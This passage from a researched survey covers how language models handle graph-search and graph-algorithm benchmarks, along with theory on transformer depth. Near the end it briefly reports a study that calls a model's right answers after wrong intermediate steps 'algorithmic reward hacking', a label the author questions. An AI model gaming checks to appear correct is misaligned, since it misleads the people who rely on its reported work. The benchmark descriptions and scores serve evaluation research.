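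The sets of graphs may differ too. Rameshkumar and colleagues count 7,770 hard graphs, 680 from NLGraph's standard version and 7,090 from its extended version. The 2023 scores come from the standard version alone.

Even so, scores of 96% and 99% under a rule that gives no credit for guessing leave little room for improvement. NLGraph's connectivity task can no longer distinguish between strong models. The rerun didn't include the other seven tasks, so it doesn't show how reasoning models would do on the Hamilton path task.

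### Why the hard questions were shallow

NLGraph's hard connectivity graphs have 26 to 35 nodes, which sounds demanding, but few of their nodes are far apart. In an ER graph with *n* nodes and edge probability *p*, the average distance between two nodes is approximately

(ln *n* − γ) / ln(*pn*) + 1/2

where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The smallest and sparsest of the hard graphs have *n* = 26 and *p* = 0.3, which makes *pn* = 7.8:

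(3.258 − 0.577) / 2.054 + 0.5 ≈ 1.8

The other hard settings give lower values. The formula assumes a single ER graph, whereas Wang and colleagues probably built many of these graphs from separate pieces. That makes little difference, because a piece with 13 nodes and *p* = 0.3 has an average distance of only about 2.0.

Adding nodes to such a graph barely deepens the search, and can make it shallower. With 1,000 nodes and *p* = 0.3, 30% of pairs share an edge and almost all the others share a neighbour, so the average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. If the tester lowers *p* to keep the average degree the same, distances grow, but only with the logarithm of *n*. At an average degree of about 7.8, a thousand times as many nodes would add 3.4 steps. A tester who wants questions that take 50 or 100 steps has to build long paths into the graph.

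### Lookahead

Distance to the goal is an imperfect measure of how much searching a question requires. If the nodes form a single line, the goal may be 100 edges away, but each node has only one way forward. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore use a measure called lookahead, which comes from earlier work on small transformers trained to search graphs. Lookahead is the number of breadth-first search steps needed to know which first move leads to the goal. The search stops when it reaches the goal, or earlier if all the nodes left to explore descend from the same first move.

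Their paper includes a directed graph with five edges: 2→3, 4→1, 3→6, 5→4 and 5→3. The start is node 5 and the goal is node 6.

1. The first step reaches nodes 4 and 3. Neither is the goal, and each is a different first move, so the choice is still open.
2. The second step reaches node 1 (through 4) and node 6 (through 3). Node 6 is the goal, so the right first move is 3.

The lookahead is 2, the same as the distance. Suppose the graph continued from node 6 with the edges 6→7 and 7→8, and the goal were node 8. The third step would reach only node 7, because node 1 has no outgoing edges. Every node left to explore would then descend from node 3, so the search could stop with a lookahead of 3, although the goal is 4 edges away. Extending the line to node 100 would leave the lookahead at 3.

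### How DeepRD controls depth

The Deep Reasoning Dataset, or DeepRD, contains 2,220 questions with lookaheads from 2 to 800. Its generator first builds a path of the required length from start to goal. It then adds decoy branches of about the same length, so that the start node has 2, 4, 8 or 16 outgoing edges and only one leads to the goal. Next it attaches extra nodes, favouring connections to nodes that already have many edges, and undoes any addition that changes the lookahead. Finally it shuffles the node numbers. There are ten questions for each combination of lookahead and number of branches.

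A second set of questions uses chains, which have no branches at all and are between 2 and 1,536 edges long.

Each graph also comes as a proof problem in everyday language. Every node becomes a made-up adjective and every edge a rule, such as "If Alyssa is movo, then Alyssa is retil." The model gets one fact about Alyssa and another to prove. It has to give only the next step of the proof, whereas the graph version requires the whole path.

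So guessing works in the proof version but not in the graph version. With two branches, a random first move is right half the time.

### Where accuracy falls

On the graph questions, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and ended at or near zero. The ordinary models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, dropped first. The reasoning models dropped at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the full version of OpenAI's o3 on only a few settings. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

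In the proof version, accuracy dropped much earlier, at a lookahead of about 16 to 32, and then levelled off near the rate for guessing, which is about one half with two branches and one quarter with four. o3 was also close to that rate at lookaheads of 300 and 512, although it wrote many tokens. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy, but it typically wrote fewer than ten tokens, so it was probably guessing more often than the others.

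Oddly, the version with the shorter answer was harder. Part of the reason may be that the made-up words and varied sentences make the prompt much longer than a list of number pairs. A model that only has to name the next step may also be less likely to trace the whole path.

With ten questions for each combination, it is uncertain exactly where accuracy drops. A score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The general pattern is more certain because it appears in every model and at every number of branches.

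### What the chains show

In DeepRD's branching graphs, a greater lookahead also means a longer path to write out and a longer list of edges to read. With 16 branches and a lookahead of 800, the list has at least 12,800 edges. The chains help separate these difficulties from the difficulty of searching, because a chain requires no search.

Models did better on chains than on graphs with two branches, but their accuracy still fell sharply at large depths. When Rameshkumar and colleagues listed the chain's edges in path order, however, all the models were nearly perfect. The difficulty was therefore in repeatedly finding the next edge in a shuffled list without a mistake, rather than in writing a long answer.

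Rameshkumar and colleagues take the chain results as further evidence of a limit on reasoning. The results could equally be evidence of imperfect lookup, because small errors add up over a long path. A model that finds the right next edge 99.5% of the time and never notices its mistakes would complete 95% of paths with 10 steps, 61% with 100, 37% with 200 and 2% with 800. On a plot whose horizontal axis doubles at each mark, accuracy would seem to drop suddenly, even though the model is equally reliable at every step.

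The chance of error per step probably isn't constant, though. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gave models a list of equal pairs and asked whether two other items must also be equal, which amounts to a test of graph connectivity. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from about 0.04% when the two items were 3 steps apart to 0.78% when they were 7 apart. With a constant chance of error per step, it would have little more than doubled. The 0.04% figure may reflect only a few mistakes, but the rise suggests that each step gets harder as the search spreads to more nodes.

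In the same study, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than the reasoning models when it ran without a long chain of reasoning. Its error rate was 4% for items one step apart, 58% at two steps and about 85% at three. The items in all these cases were connected, so the correct answer was "yes", but at two and three steps the model mostly answered "no".

### Did the models run out of room?

A model that runs out of output tokens before it finishes will fail however well it reasons. A critic had raised this objection to an earlier study of reasoning models on puzzles, so Rameshkumar and colleagues checked the recorded reason each reply ended. R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the limit. Their token counts rose with lookahead until the middle of the range, then fell as the questions got deeper. For the largest graphs, some requests exceeded what the service would accept, and the study excluded these instead of counting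 them as errors.

For the two reasoning models, this rules out truncated replies as the main cause. They may still have ended their searches too early, which would also explain the falling token counts. The check is less conclusive for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which did hit the limit at many lookaheads.

### What went wrong in the reasoning

OpenAI doesn't release its models' reasoning, but R1's is public. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 40 of R1's failed attempts at graphs with a lookahead of at least 300. R1 answered that there was no path in half of them and gave a wrong path in the other half. An attempt could contain more than one kind of error.

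| Error | "No path" (20 attempts) | Wrong path (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked an edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge leaving the start node | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

In one attempt, R1 found a single edge leaving the start node and wrote "That's the only one", although there were others. After a mistake like this, it usually reasoned correctly along the wrong branch until it reached a dead end. In most of the wrong paths, R1 had overlooked a real edge and then invented one between nodes that weren't connected.

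These errors fit the lookup explanation. R1 seems to have been able to search a graph, but it failed because it misread the list at some point and didn't go back to check.

### Depth tests on newer models

No one appears to have published DeepRD results for newer models. Several tests from 2026 control depth, but they differ too much from DeepRD to show whether accuracy now drops at a different depth. None of them includes the leading models of late 2026.

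The closest is *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026), which builds its graphs from citations between recent scientific papers. The model reads the papers' reference lists, mixed with unrelated material such as essays or computer code, and has to say whether a chain of citations in either direction links one paper to another. Depth here is the number of papers on the chain, including both ends. Decoy chains of the same length start from both papers, so searching backwards from the goal is no easier than searching forwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these yes/no questions and on questions where exactly one of four candidate papers is reachable.

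| Model | Yes/no: 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Four candidates: 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 96 | 58 | 53 | 100 | 86 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 66 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 68 | 67 | 92 | 90 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 100 | 85 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 82 | 68 | 58 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94 | 71 | 50 | 51 | 74 | 76 | 62 |
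| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Two smaller Qwen3.5 models showed a similar decline. Each score is based on 26 to 43 questions, so a 10-point difference between models means little. The fall from depth 4 or 8 to depth 32 is far too large to be due to chance.

The prompts averaged about 170,000 tokens at every depth, so increasing prompt length cannot explain the decline, which is an advantage over DeepRD. The prompts' overall length does help explain why the decline starts so early, since finding one reference in a document that long is much harder than finding a pair of numbers in a short list.

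At depths of 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes/no question, but they did better when choosing among four candidate papers. To test whether they were searching that deeply, Tran and Saparov added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, which was never correct. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it chose the new option 85 times out of 100, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. Luna apparently stopped searching when a negative answer was available. Some of its earlier success may have come from picking the paper with the most closely related title, a shortcut that Tran and Saparov acknowledge is possible.

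All the results in the table come from runs at low reasoning effort. In a separate comparison that mixed several tasks, high effort raised Luna's score from 38% to 48%, but didn't reliably help Gemini 3.8 Flash or the smallest Qwen model. That comparison didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two OpenAI models.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) gives models facts and rules in the logic-programming language Prolog and asks a yes/no question. Accuracy still declined at greater depths, even with high effort. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate to a depth of 16 and declined at 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 to a depth of 12, but dropped sharply between 14 and 16 and was near chance at 22. Most other models declined after 10. These depths are close to those at which R1 and o3-mini failed on DeepRD's proof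 questions a year earlier, though the two tests may count steps differently.

Training can push the limit much further, at least on simple graphs. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a modified version of DeepRD's proof questions. They raised the lookahead gradually and had the model name the next step without writing any reasoning. It reached 98% on questions with lookaheads of up to 256, compared with about 45% for the same model trained on the full range from the start. But even the deepest questions had only two branches, and the model had practised on questions from the same generator.

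Tools are a more practical remedy when a program can do the task. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different kind of next-step prediction, with high reasoning effort. Without tools, each got 3 out of 100 questions right at a depth of 127, but their accuracy stayed stable as depth increased when they could use tools.

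## What goes wrong when graphs get larger?

Good reasoning models from 2025 solved almost every problem on graphs of about 10 nodes, but only about half of those on graphs of 140 nodes. They usually chose a suitable algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out, often by overlooking an edge. Longer prompts can also lower accuracy, even when the graph stays the same.

### Nine tasks on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes

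GrAlgoBench has the most detailed results by size. Zhang and colleagues cut its 2,700 graphs out of real networks, 50 for each combination of nine tasks and six size ranges. They divided the tasks into three groups by the method that solves them.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Enumeration (checking every possibility) | highest degree; triangle with the largest total node weight; size of the largest clique |
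| Exploration (searching and backtracking) | number of paths down a tree whose total weight exceeds a threshold; number of nodes within *k* steps; diameter |
| Intuition (greedy algorithms, which take the best option at each step) | size of the largest *k*-core; weight of the minimum spanning tree; node that can reach the fewest others within a set distance |

A *k*-core is a part of the graph in which every node has at least *k* neighbours that also belong to that part.

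Zhang and colleagues assigned the groups by giving models 300 random graphs per task and having another model, Qwen2.5-72B, identify the method in each reply. Three postgraduates with competitive programming experience checked a subset and reached almost the same judgements.

The table gives average scores for the four larger size ranges, with pass@k first and cons@k second.

| Model | 31–50 nodes | 51–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
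|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 / 8 | 16 / 1 | 11 / 3 | 10 / 1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57 / 23 | 45 / 13 | 32 / 8 | 27 / 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87 / 63 | 78 / 43 | 59 / 27 | 47 / 20 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 87 / 74 | 75 / 55 | 49 / 38 | 34 / 22 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 100 / 97 | 96 / 86 | 76 / 58 | 60 / 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not run | not run | 61 / 45 | 50 / 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | not run | not run | 46 / 40 | 50 / 41 |

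On graphs of 8 to 15 nodes, at least one of Qwen3-32B's eight replies was right for 100% of the questions (pass@k), and its most common answer was right for 98% (cons@k). On the largest graphs, these scores fell to 47% and 20%. GPT-5-mini is an exception to the decline, since it did slightly better on the largest graphs than on those of 81 to 120 nodes.

Small differences in this table mean little, partly because the published figures are inconsistent. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the largest graphs, Zhang and colleagues give an average pass@k of 50%, but their scores for the three groups average 60%, the figure used here. For Qwen3-32B on graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, their task-by-task scores average 72% instead of 78%. DeepSeek-R1 has identical pass@k and cons@k scores in every group at the two largest sizes, which suggests only one reply per question counted. Its averages of 55% and 45% are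 therefore hard to compare with the others.

### Why some tasks get harder faster

The three groups start out equally easy and then separate, as Qwen3-32B's pass@k scores show:

| Nodes | Enumeration | Exploration | Intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 16–30 | 99 | 98 | 96 |
| 31–50 | 99 | 93 | 69 |
| 51–80 | 89 | 87 | 59 |
| 81–120 | 92 | 59 | 25 |
| 121–160 | 80 | 43 | 19 |

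Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are relatively good at systematic enumeration and poor at reasoning that relies on intuition. But the algorithms they group under intuition are just as mechanical as the others. For example, Kruskal's algorithm for the minimum spanning tree sorts the edges by weight and adds each one unless it would close a cycle.

How easily a single mistake changes the answer may explain more of the difference between tasks. The weight of a spanning tree on 100 nodes is the sum of 99 edge weights, and one wrong edge usually changes the total. The size of the largest clique, by contrast, is a small whole number, so a model with eight tries has a good chance of getting it right at least once. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-32B scored 80% on the clique task by pass@k but 26% by cons@k.

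Repeated guessing may also explain why models often did better at finding the diameter, which requires a search from every node, than at counting the nodes within *k* steps of one node. The diameter is a small number, so it is easier to guess, and the advantage nearly disappears under cons@k, where the diameter score is higher in only 2 of 20 comparisons (ten models at two sizes). Zhang and colleagues were surprised by the result and attribute it to training data that favours classic problems.

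Guessing can't explain the whole gap between the groups. On graphs of 81 to 120 nodes, Qwen3-32B's cons@k was 51% on enumeration, 21% on exploration and 9% on intuition. The groups also use different networks, with web links in one and flight routes in another, so the type of graph may contribute to the gap.

### The same graph with longer names

To separate the effect of a longer prompt from that of a harder problem, Zhang and colleagues built 50 graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges each and changed only the length of the node names. The five resulting sets of prompts had average lengths from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On the task of finding the heaviest triangle, DeepSeek-R1's pass@k fell from 100% with the shortest prompts to 22% with the longest, and gpt-oss-120B's fell from 68% to 10%.

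The model has the same edges to examine and the same triangles to compare in every version, so a harder graph problem cannot explain the drop. Longer names spread the edges over more text, but they are also harder to copy and to tell apart, and they make the model's own working longer.

Long names could make a model's working much longer. If the prompt lists every node once and every edge once, it contains 80 + 2 × 200 = 480 names, so each name takes up about 8 tokens in the shortest version and 133 in the longest. In the longest version, writing out all 200 edges with full names would take about 53,000 tokens, but Zhang and colleagues' general settings capped replies at 32,768. A model that didn't abbreviate the names might run out of room before it reached an answer. Keeping the names short and placing unrelated text between the edges would be a cleaner test of reading over long distances.

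The longest prompts in this experiment are also much longer than those in the main results. GrAlgoBench's largest graphs average 139 nodes and 408 edges, which take 955 names to write out, or about 8,000 tokens at 8 tokens per name. The experiment therefore shows that long prompts can seriously hurt performance, but not how much of the decline from 8 to 160 nodes is due to length.

### What the errors look like

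To find out where the reasoning failed, Zhang and colleagues collected the replies with wrong final answers. Qwen2.5-72B divided each reply into sections, and OpenAI's o3-mini gave each section one or more error labels. The three postgraduates reviewed a subset and found the labels consistent with their own judgement, but the paper gives no rate of agreement. The table shows the distribution of labels for Qwen3-32B's replies. Figures marked "about" are the remainder after subtracting the published shares from 100%.

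| Type of error | Exploration | Intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the algorithm wrongly | 35.3 | 48.6 |
| Misremembering the graph | about 21.5 | more than 21 |
| Choosing a wrong or inefficient algorithm | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Redundant steps | 37.7 | about 24 |

Models executed an algorithm incorrectly six to nine times as often as they chose the wrong one. Execution errors include skipping a node or edge, misjudging a condition, and updating a list or total incorrectly. With reasoning off, misremembered edges and nodes made up as much as 42.6% of the error labels in one group.

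Redundant steps differ from the other errors because Zhang and colleagues define redundancy as a flaw in a reply whose answer is correct. It is therefore odd that redundancy is the largest category among wrong answers. Repetition may still do harm by using up tokens or causing confusion. If redundancy is excluded, execution errors make up about 57% of the remaining labels on exploration tasks, misremembering about 35% and the choice of algorithm about 9%.

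Execution errors and memory errors can overlap, as one published example shows. Qwen3-32B had to count the London streets exactly four steps from Westwell Road Approach. It searched correctly for three steps and reached Ellison Road. When it listed that road's neighbours, it left out Cleveland Road, the only street at distance four, so it answered 0 instead of 1. This one mistake was labelled as a memory error for the missing edge and as two execution errors, an omission for not following the edge and a misjudged condition for the final answer. Other cases like this would make execution errors seem to be the original cause more often than they are.

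In another example, Qwen3-32B chose a suitable method, Kruskal's algorithm, for a spanning tree on 50 streets. It listed all the edges of weight 1 and 2 but gave their total as 16 instead of 18. Later it found only four of the six edges of weight 4. Overlooked edges were also common in DeepSeek-R1's failures on deep searches.

### Do the models' self-checks help?

Reasoning models often check their own work, but Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these checks are ineffective. They split the models' replies at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", where models tend to be especially uncertain about what comes next. They then used Qwen2.5-72B to identify which segments were self-checks and to label a self-check as effective if it correctly identified an earlier error. On most tasks, fewer than 30% of the self-checks were effective.

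The models used few tokens after finding the answer. When a reply by QwQ-32B contained the right answer, on average at least 88% of its tokens came before or within that answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the excess length to checks the models made before reaching the answer.

The 30% figure is weak evidence that checking is useless, because a check that finds no error may be correct. If a model made a mistake in one step out of ten, checked every step and caught every mistake, only 10% of its checks would find an error. The share of errors that the checks catch would be more informative. The instructions to the judging model were also looser than the definition, since they asked whether a segment effectively evaluated or verified the earlier text. Zhang and colleagues describe human reviews of the algorithm and error labels, but they describe no such review of these judgements.

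### Can a model repeat the graph it has just read?

A more direct way to study misread edges is to ask the model which edges a graph has. *Microstructures and Accuracy of Graph Recall by Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and Kleinberg, 2024) adapts a test that psychologists use on people. The model reads a short description of a graph with 5 to 30 nodes, repeats the last words of a series of sentences as an unrelated exercise, and then says which pairs of nodes share an edge. The description stays in the conversation throughout, so the test measures whether the model can find information in earlier text rather than memory in the human sense.

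The table gives accuracy over all pairs, then the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of reported edges that exist) with recall (the share of existing edges that the model reports). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Source of the graphs | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships | 71.6 / 72.3 | 99.8 / 99.8 | 51.1 / 34.6 |
| California roads | 95.5 / 93.0 | 98.1 / 98.0 | 44.7 / 31.9 |
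| Co-authors | 72.5 / 65.1 | 98.7 / 97.9 | 46.3 / 47.4 |
| Protein interactions | 53.7 / 44.5 | 77.0 / 76.8 | 54.1 / 46.6 |
| ER graphs | 55.2 / 49.5 | 60.3 / 44.0 | 52.4 / 22.3 |

GPT-4 was nearly perfect on three of the five sources but poor on ER graphs, where its F1 was 44% and its accuracy was 60%. As in GraphQA, the edge probability *p* ranged from 0 to 1 for those graphs, so about half of all pairs had an edge. Reporting an edge for every pair would have a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, which gives an average F1 of about 61%. Always giving the same answer would have an accuracy of about 50%.

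The models were all early ones, and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a model could fail at a graph task before any reasoning began. The table can't show why ER graphs were so difficult, because the sources differ in structure, number of edges and the wording of the description.

Wang, Cui and Kleinberg also conclude that models tend to omit edges more often than they add false ones. Their measure of the number of edges was too low in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and source, though clearly so in only six. This measure is less direct than a count of omitted and false edges because it comes from a statistical model that also includes terms for triangles and stars.

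### Checking every step of a search

Even a model that reads every edge correctly has to keep track of where it is in the search. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. The tester can supply the correct state before each step, which measures how well the model performs a single step. Or the model can continue from the state its last step produced, so one mistake can spoil all the later steps.

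Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GraphStateEval*, chose the second approach. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, to write out the full state of an algorithm at every step. For a breadth-first search, the state includes the visited set (all the nodes found so far) and the queue (those whose neighbours it still has to examine). A search from node 0 in the six-node graph with edges 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 2-3 and 4-5 goes like this:

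| Node examined | Queue afterwards | Visited set |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | empty | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The graphs had 3 to 12 nodes and five different shapes. On paths, the model's record of the steps stayed nearly perfect at every size. On sparse random graphs it got much worse beyond about 6 nodes, while on dense random graphs and complete graphs it often held up until about 10 nodes. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the difference to shallower searches in dense graphs. The number of edges alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, at least in graphs this small.

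The model often gave the right final answer after recording wrong steps. Kapoor and colleagues call this "algorithmic reward hacking", but some of the mistakes may have been harmless. If the model wrote the first queue above as 2, 1 instead of 1, 2, it would fail the exact comparison but still find all the right nodes and distances. The researchers describe the results as exploratory because they tested one model with one random seed.

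### From 10 to 10,000 nodes

GraphGym covers a much wider range of graph sizes than GrAlgoBench. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers that Wang and colleagues report when models worked from the text alone, without code. The DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen rows are each averages over four models. The last two rows give estimated prompt lengths in tokens, first for a graph with as many edges as nodes and then for one in which a quarter of all pairs of nodes share an edge.

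| | 10 nodes | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 83.5 | 57.6 | 34.4 | 20.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 84.8 | 58.4 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron | 70.1 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek models | 72.3 | 38.3 | 18.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen models | 53.5 | 29.8 | 14.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama models | 35.7 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Average | 66.7 | 38.8 | 19.8 | 10.4 |
| Tokens, sparse graph | 225 | 1,035 | 9,135 | 117,113 |
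| Tokens, dense graph | 231 | 7,863 | 752,344 | 97.5 million |

The average falls most between 10 and 100 nodes, by 28 percentage points. A sparse graph of 100 nodes takes up only about 1,000 tokens, which is short for any of these models, so long text is unlikely to be the main reason for this first drop. On a larger graph, the model has more nodes to visit, more intermediate results to keep and more chances to make a mistake.

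Larger graphs can also be too long to fit into a prompt. A BA graph with 10,000 nodes and *m* = 3 needs about 273,000 tokens, and an ER graph of the same size with *p* = 0.05 needs 19.5 million. Only very sparse graphs of that size fit. Wang and colleagues also stopped generating a graph if it took more than ten minutes, so some tasks have no large version. The scores at different sizes therefore come from somewhat different tasks and kinds of graph. Some answers are yes/no, so lucky guesses may account for part of the 10.4% score at the largest size.

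GraphGym also combines up to four basic tasks in one question. Averaged over all sizes, the text score was 39.6% for a single task, 36.1% for two, 31.5% for three and 25.1% for four. This decline is milder than if a model had to solve each part separately with a 40% chance of success, which would give only 16% on two-part questions. One reason is that the averages mix small and large graphs. A model that solves nearly everything on 10 nodes and nearly nothing on 10,000 will have a similar average whether the question has one part or two. Another is that the most common kind of combination adds a constraint to a task, which may not require two full solutions.

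### Graphwalks

OpenAI introduced Graphwalks alongside GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to test reasoning over long prompts. The new models could read up to 1 million tokens, according to *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. Graphwalks fills much of that space with a list of directed edges between nodes named with meaningless strings of characters.

The benchmark has two tasks. One is a breadth-first search, in which the model must find the nodes a fixed number of edges away from a given node, according to the technology news site The Decoder. In the other, the model must find a node's parents, the nodes with an edge leading to that node. The prompt includes solved examples and an instruction to give the answer as a list of nodes on the last line. The score is F1, so a reply that lists three of the four correct nodes and one wrong node scores 75%.

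Scores on the search task have risen quickly for prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 scored 61.7%, about the same as OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. The other figures in the table come from the AI Stats leaderboard.

| Model | Date | Search task, under 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 61.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 94 |
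| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 93 |

AI Stats also lists 93% for GPT-5 Pro, but it copied that figure from GPT-5.4, a later model.

Longer prompts remained much harder. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard for the same task with more than 128,000 tokens, listed scores for seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led with 80.0%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. The average was 35.0%, so the other four models averaged about 15%. Each developer tested its own models, so the amount of reasoning allowed and the exact prompt lengths may differ. All of these models predate the leading ones of late 2026.

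A longer Graphwalks prompt usually contains a larger graph, with more nodes to visit and more to list at the end, so the extra text may not explain the whole gap between the two leaderboards.

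## Why do transformers find graph search hard to learn?

A transformer with a few dozen layers can in principle search deep graphs, and small transformers sometimes learn to. The difficulty is mostly in training. Random graphs rarely require deep search, standard training can reward copying instead of searching, and models learn less reliably as graphs grow. It is less clear how much these problems explain the mistakes of large models, which can write out their steps.

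### How a search moves through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the vector for one token take in information from the vectors of other tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. A harder question doesn't get more layers, so the model can do more work on it only by writing more tokens, each of which requires another pass through all the layers.

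If a search advanced by one edge per layer, a model with 6 layers could look at most 6 edges ahead before producing any output. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that small transformers can learn a faster method. They gave models a start node, a goal node and a directed graph without cycles, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal. In the trained models, the vector for each node holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets.

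In a chain of nine nodes, 1→2→…→9, the first layer reads the edges, which gives node 1 the set {1, 2} and node 2 the set {2, 3}. The second layer merges those two sets, so node 1 has {1, 2, 3}. Node 3 is now the furthest node in node 1's set, so the third layer adds node 3's set, {3, 4, 5}. The fourth layer adds node 5's set, {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}.

| After layer | Set of node 1 | Set of node 3 | Set of node 5 | Distance covered from node 1 |
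|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 | 4 |
| 4 | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 | 8 |

Three rounds of merging cover a distance of 8, and a fourth would cover 16. The method also works backwards, with each vector holding the nodes that lead to its node. Saparov and colleagues checked which direction two models searched in. One mostly searched backwards from the goal, and the other showed a mixed pattern.

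To find the algorithm the model used, researchers changed one attention weight at a time and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. They then replaced node numbers in the prompt to see what information each important weight depended on. Across 2,000 graphs, they could trace an unbroken series of merges along the path in almost every case, but they found no such pattern in an untrained model.

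The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed for the graphs that fit into their input, so they didn't have to double the distance with each merge to do well in training. Saparov and colleagues think this is why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 (the number of breadth-first steps needed to choose the first move) could also solve lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger ones.

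### How many layers does a graph task need?

With doubling, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) proved more general results of this kind. They sort graph tasks into three main groups by the size of transformer that can solve them. In their results, *N* is roughly the number of nodes plus edges.

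| Group | Examples | Size that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | counting nodes or edges, edge existence, node degree | 1 layer, with very short vectors |
| Parallelizable | connectivity, cycle check, minimum spanning forest | about log *N* layers, for some tasks with blank extra tokens or longer vectors |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, reachability in directed graphs | about log *N* layers, with vectors somewhat longer than √*N* |

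They also proved that a single layer cannot solve connectivity, cycle check or shortest path unless its size grows almost in proportion to *N*.

Whether connectivity needs a logarithmic number of layers depends on a conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture is that many computers with small memories need a number of rounds of messages that grows with log *n* to tell one cycle of *n* nodes from two separate cycles of *n*/2 nodes. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so the two graphs look the same near any node, and information has to travel a long way to distinguish them. If the conjecture holds, every task in the parallelizable group needs at least logarithmic depth when the vectors are short. The minimum depth for the search group is unknown, and none of the results shows that a task on the list needs more than logarithmic depth.

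The proofs assume that each vector is much shorter than the prompt, that numbers have limited precision, and that a layer can apply any function to a single vector. The last assumption strengthens the impossibility results, because even such a powerful layer isn't enough, but it weakens the results showing that a transformer can solve a problem, because a real layer can compute much less.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that, for any *d*, some transformer with *d* layers can solve connectivity on every graph of up to 2^((*d* − 20)/2) nodes. This limit is 32 nodes for 30 layers, 1,024 for 40 and about a million for 60. But the construction lengthens the input to about *n*³ tokens for *n* nodes, or more than a billion tokens for 1,024 nodes. So a modest number of layers can be enough, but the result doesn't show that any practical model works this way.

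A proof that some transformer can do a task also leaves open whether training will find it. Sanford and colleagues trained a transformer with 60 million parameters on GraphQA tasks, with these results:

| Task | Group | 1,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge exists | Retrieval | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Node degree | Retrieval | 31.5 | 91.7 |
| Connectivity | Parallelizable | 92.9 | 98.0 |
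| Shortest path | Search | 57.4 | 97.2 |
| Triangle count | none of the three | 33.4 | 40.5 |

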